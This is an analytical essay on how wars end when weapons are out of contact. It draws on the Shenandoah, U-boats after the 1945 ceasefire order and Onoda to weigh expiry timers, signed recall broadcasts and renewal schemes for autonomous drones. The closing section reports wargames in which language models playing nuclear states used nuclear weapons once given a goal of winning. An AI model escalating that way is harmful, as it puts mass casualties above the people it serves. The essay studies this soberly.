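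No one ever ordered the ship to return. The Confederate agent who had bought it wrote to Waddell in June with the bad news, but found it "impossible to give specific instructions" for the ship, and the government that could have done so had collapsed. Emerging Civil War's *Captain James Waddell of CSS Shenandoah* (2025) recounts that Waddell sailed to Liverpool and surrendered to the British in November, explaining that he had come partly to "learn the news". The American minister in London called him a pirate for continuing after his prisoners had told him of the surrender. British government lawyers found no grounds to prosecute on the facts as Waddell stated them.

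### Submarines that could not hear

On 4 May 1945 the German navy ordered its submarines to cease attacks. The next day U-853 sank the coal ship Black Point off Rhode Island, killing 12 of the 46 people aboard. Hamilton, in *A Re-evaluation of U-853's Final War Patrol*, thinks the submarine's young captain probably never received the order, though other writers have often blamed his recklessness. By then German submarines stayed underwater almost continuously, drawing air through a snorkel. Hamilton writes that this cut losses to radar-equipped aircraft by a factor of ten. It also made the submarines harder to recall, because long snorkel voyages damaged the aerials and radio reception got worse with depth. American forces sank U-853 on 6 May, so the captain could never be asked whether he had received the order. They sank U-881 the same day, and it had probably missed the order too, according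 to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 047*.

Late on 7 May, another captain, Emil Klusmeier of U-2336, sank two merchant ships off the Scottish coast, killing nine people, according to The Courier's *VE Day 75th anniversary*. He survived and later said that he had not received the order. According to the website Scottish Shipwrecks, it is unclear whether this was true or he wanted one success before the war ended. The site also reports that British seabed detectors had picked up the submarine, but that the defenders did not act because the ceasefire was only hours away.

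Two more crews heard the order and said they doubted it. The captain of U-977 told American interrogators that he had picked up fragments of signals and suspected the enemy had sent them, partly because they were uncoded and signed "Allied Committee". He reached Argentina on 17 August, after 107 days at sea, according to the U-boat Archive's *Report on the Interrogation of Prisoners from U-977* (1945). The captain of U-530 also claimed to have taken the messages for an enemy trick, though they came over his regular wavelength. His interrogators had little doubt that he knew they were genuine, according to the U-boat Archive's *Resume of Interrogation of Lieut.(j.g.) Otto Wermuth*. Both captains hoped for better treatment in Argentina, which gave them a reason to claim doubt. Neither is known to have attacked anything after the order.

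Most submarine crews did obey. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Victory in Europe* counts 98 submarines that surrendered in port and 52 at sea. It also reports that on 5 May the German staff apparently sent a codeword telling crews to sink their own submarines. Admiral Dönitz, who had succeeded Hitler, cancelled the order within eight minutes, but crews still sank 87 submarines that day. Some may have missed the cancellation and others may have ignored it.

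### An order in person

Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, went on fighting on the Philippine island of Lubang for 29 years after Japan surrendered. Within months of the surrender, he and his three companions found leaflets announcing that the war was over, but they decided that these were fakes, and later dismissed letters and photographs from their families too. One companion gave himself up in 1950 and the other two died in gunfights, the second in 1972. The group reportedly killed about 30 islanders. In February 1974 a Japanese traveller found Onoda, who said he would stop only if his commander ordered it. The Japanese government located the commander, a former major who had become a bookseller, and flew him to Lubang. Onoda surrendered in March after the commander read him the order.

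A loitering munition can't question prisoners or judge that a neutral captain has no reason to lie, as Waddell did when he learnt of the peace. If the channel its makers built for orders fails, news of a ceasefire can't reach it any other way. But it will carry out any valid order that does arrive, whereas pride, loyalty or fear of the gallows might lead a human commander to refuse.

These cases therefore give little reason to trust human judgement out of contact. Onoda had plenty of evidence that the war was over and plenty of time to consider it. The cases are better evidence that a force needs a way to end its attacks without having to persuade anyone. For machines, there are roughly three ways to do this: an expiry time, a recall broadcast, or permission that lapses unless a commander renews it.

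### Three hours on average, six at most

Suppose an army launches 10 reusable drones an hour and each stops attacking six hours after launch. At any moment 60 are active, and their ages are spread evenly between zero and six hours. If a ceasefire begins and none of them hears of it, they have three hours left on average and six at most. If each makes one attack every ten hours, the army will breach the ceasefire 18 times:

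60 × 3 × 0.1 = 18.

The number of breaches falls as the drones expire, from 5.5 in the first hour to 0.5 in the sixth. With single-use munitions, those still flying would have slightly more than three hours left on average, because some of those launched earlier would already have attacked.

Shortening the life to three hours at the same launch rate would leave 30 drones active, with an average of 1.5 hours left, and reduce the breaches to 4.5. But the army would have half as many drones in the air during the war. To keep 60 in the air, it would have to launch 20 an hour, and there would be 9 breaches. So the army can halve the breaches and keep the same number of drones in the air if it doubles its launches, which a commander short of crews might refuse to do.

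Assuming a steady launch rate may understate the number of attacks, because armies sometimes attack hardest just before a truce, to take ground while they still can. If this army launched all 60 drones in the last few minutes, each would have almost six hours left, and together they would make nearly 36 attacks. Negotiators could prevent this by agreeing on the ceasefire six hours ahead and requiring both sides to stop launching immediately, so that every drone would have expired by the time the ceasefire began. Weapons that wait on the seabed for 90 days would, if laid at a steady rate, have an average of 45 days left, and few ceasefires could be delayed that long.

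### Recall or renewal

A weapon that misses a recall broadcast keeps attacking. Under a renewal system, headquarters might instead send a message every hour that extends permission to attack for another hour, and a weapon that misses the message stops. To end the war, headquarters stops sending the messages.

| Device | If no message reaches the weapon after a ceasefire | If the enemy jams the weapon in battle |
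|---|---|---|
| Six-hour expiry | Stops within six hours | Carries on until it expires |
| Recall broadcast alone | Carries on until its fuel or ammunition runs out | Carries on |
| Hourly renewal | Stops within an hour | Stops within an hour |

Renewal is a stop rule with a delay. It works best at a ceasefire and worst in a battle against an enemy who is good at jamming, so an army that objects to a stop rule will object to hourly renewal for the same reason. The army might accept a longer interval, such as the 48 hours in the earlier example of a submerged vehicle, because an enemy would have to keep jamming for two days to disarm the weapon.

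Recall is more likely to work at a ceasefire than in battle, because the enemy also wants the message to get through. The 60 drones are probably flying over enemy territory, among the enemy's jammers. A ceasefire agreement could require both sides to switch off their jammers, and even to rebroadcast each other's recall messages. Submerged vehicles could still miss the recall, as U-853 may have. An army could use recall to stop most weapons in the first few minutes and expiry to stop the rest.

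### A recall that the enemy can forge

An enemy that could send a false recall could stop every weapon that accepted it. Commanders may therefore prefer weapons that nobody can recall. The two German captains' stories show that a force under pressure will at least claim to suspect a trick.

Digital signatures could solve much of this problem. Headquarters can sign a recall with a secret key, and each weapon can carry a matching public key that checks signatures but cannot produce them. An enemy who takes apart a captured drone therefore learns nothing that helps forge a recall. The other side could also safely rebroadcast the recall, because the signature is valid whoever transmits it. Each recall needs a date or serial number so that the enemy cannot record one during an earlier truce and replay it.

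The remaining risks come mostly from people, who may steal the secret key, bribe an officer who holds it or capture the headquarters where it is kept. Requiring two officers to sign a recall makes forgery harder, but then the death of either one can make a recall impossible. Using a different key for each group of weapons limits the damage from a theft, but requires sending more recalls when the war ends.

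A machine would also apply its test for genuine messages too literally. The captain of U-977 was suspicious of uncoded messages from the Allies, but when nobody cancelled them he worked out that Germany had lost. A drone would have kept rejecting them. If a government collapses and its keys are lost, as the Confederacy's could have been, nobody, including the victor, can sign a valid recall, but an expiry time would still stop the drone.

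The eight-minute scuttling order shows the risk of a recall that makes weapons destroy themselves, since a mistaken or forged one would do permanent damage. If the recall makes them return or wait instead, headquarters can correct the mistake, provided it can still reach them.

### Who halts first

Even with perfect recall, each side would like the other to go first. Some invented values show why. Suppose that a truce both sides keep is worth 5 to each, and continued fighting is worth −5. A side that halts alone gets −10, and a side that attacks an enemy who has halted gets 3. If p is the chance that the other side will halt, halting is the better choice when:

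5p − 10(1 − p) > 3p − 5(1 − p), which means p > 5/7, or about 71%.

Two governments that both want the truce may keep fighting if each thinks the other is only 60% likely to honor it. If attacking a halted enemy were worth 8 instead of 3, even complete trust would not be enough, and only a penalty for cheating could make the truce hold.

Halting in stages can help. If each side first halts a tenth of its weapons, or all those in one sector, a side that is cheated loses a tenth as much. The 71% threshold doesn't change, but each time the other side honours a stage, there is reason to raise the estimate that it will honour the next. The drawback is that halting in stages takes time, and people die during it.

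Weapons out of contact make the estimate harder. In the example, an army that had halted in good faith would still make five or six attacks in the first hour. Its enemy would see only the attacks and might conclude that the truce was a trick. A cheating government could also blame drones it could not reach, much as Klusmeier said he had never heard the order, and the claim would be hard to disprove.

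Expiry times limit that excuse. If both sides have declared a six-hour life, an attack in the seventh hour after the ceasefire is either a malfunction or a breach. To help the other side judge earlier attacks, an army could disclose how many drones it had in the air and when it launched them. The other side could then expect about 5.5 attacks in the first hour, 4.5 in the second and so on, and 20 in the first hour would look like cheating. An army would be unlikely to release these figures during a war, but they are much less sensitive once it has decided to stop. Each side would also need to verify the other's six-hour limit, which is difficult when software sets it.

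### Rules for encounters between machines

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). Their main model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which American and Soviet warships followed common rules when they met. They also draw on prize law, the old rules on which ships a warship or privateer could seize and how it had to treat their crews. Those rules were for captains who were out of contact for months. Waddell still followed some of those customs in 1865, when he spared one whaler in return for a promise of ransom and put about 200 prisoners aboard it.

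The agreement would set out what each side could expect from the other's machines. It could include notice of deployments in disputed areas and a hotline for asking about incidents as they happened. At a ceasefire, one government could use the hotline to warn another that three vehicles in a certain strait would be out of reach until Thursday, though the warning would not stop them. Horowitz and Scharre also suggest keeping autonomous systems out of some areas, such as a demilitarised zone.

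They point out that outsiders can see how a machine behaves but not its code, so rules about conduct are easier to police than rules about software, at least in peacetime. They would like the rules to be self-enforcing, so that a side that breaks them hurts itself. One candidate is a "shoot-second" rule, under which a machine fires only if fired upon. If every country adopted it, no machine would start a fight unless it wrongly concluded that it was under attack. The Patriot crew that killed two British airmen in 2003 made that mistake, believing it was defending itself. Under a shoot-second rule, one such false alarm could set off a real exchange in which every later shot complied with the rule.

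Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge other weaknesses. In the First World War, submarines had to surface to follow prize law, which exposed them to attack, so unrestricted submarine warfare replaced the rules. In 1998 and 2014, the United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, but incidents continued. An agreement of this kind is more useful for preventing a war than for ending one, because the incentive to break it is greatest once fighting has begun.

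CNAS and the Hoover Institution later tested such rules in a tabletop exercise on a crisis in the South China Sea, with large uncrewed forces on both sides. The participating experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China did not, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. Tom Shugart, who ran the exercise, argued that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its vehicles that way anyway. That makes the rules easy to accept, but it also makes the exercise weak evidence of how armed forces would treat a rule that required them to give up more.

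### The market has a referee

Scharre has compared the danger of very fast fighting to a stock-market crash. In May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, as trading programs reacted to one another. The slide in one important futures contract ended after the exchange's software paused trading in it for five seconds. Exchanges also have market-wide "circuit breakers", which normally halt American share trading for 15 minutes if the main index falls 7% in a day.

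In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre said there was no way to call a timeout in a war. He feared a "flash war" in which machines escalate faster than people can follow, though he expected fighting on that scale to be decades away.

A trading circuit breaker works because the exchange sees every trade and can refuse to carry out the next one, so traders do not have to trust each other to stop. In war, nobody sees every attack, and no third party can block either side's orders. The United Nations Security Council can demand a ceasefire and send observers, but it cannot block attacks the way an exchange blocks trades.

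Each side could build an automatic pause into its own weapons, for example stopping them for ten minutes if they made more than 50 attacks in an hour, but the enemy could trigger it with enough cheap decoys. Both sides could avoid that problem by programming their weapons to hold fire at a fixed time, such as noon to 12:10 each day, and listen for a recall signal. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by only a second or two a day, so the weapons could pause on schedule without contact. Each side would still have to trust the other to hold fire, and each could use the ten minutes to move troops safely, but breaking the pause would do far less harm than breaking a truce.

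### What wargames have found

The best-known attempt to see how such a conflict might develop is a wargame in RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. One side played China and the other played the United States and its allies, in a future East Asia where both sides had many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, described the players' moves in December 2020.

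In the game, China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyber attack on a Chinese aircraft carrier and held exercises with Japan in which their ships' missile defences were fully autonomous. China's AI then directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations, sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, the fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The game stopped there, although the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

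RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the wargame. More important for ending a war, it also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

RAND also thought escalation less likely when people make the decisions and machines take the risks. The American and Japanese side mostly worked that way, while China left more decisions to machines and had more people at risk. But the more cautious side also lost the initiative, and results like that make armed forces reluctant to be cautious.

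RAND called the work exploratory and recommended more games with other scenarios. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation warned that results depend on who plays. As an essay in War on the Rocks points out, a game played once or twice is useful partly because it shows how players reach their decisions, and the baffling blockade was the most instructive moment by that standard. The moves as described are better evidence that people misread machines and think it safe to destroy them than that machines acted too quickly for people to keep up. The players did not try to negotiate a ceasefire, so the game did not test whether they could have made one hold.

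More recent games have used AI models as the players. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had language models run two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute during a crisis. The models avoided war, even when one state received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then gave that state the explicit goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne had earlier found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations.

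League and Dawson suspect that the goals set by a game's designers matter more than any disposition in the models. If so, a system told to win may be much harder to stop than one told to hold a line until Friday. But they ran each version of the game only a few times and could not tell whether the goal or the free choice of moves explained the difference from Payne's results. Their models also directed whole states, a very different task from choosing a drone's next target.
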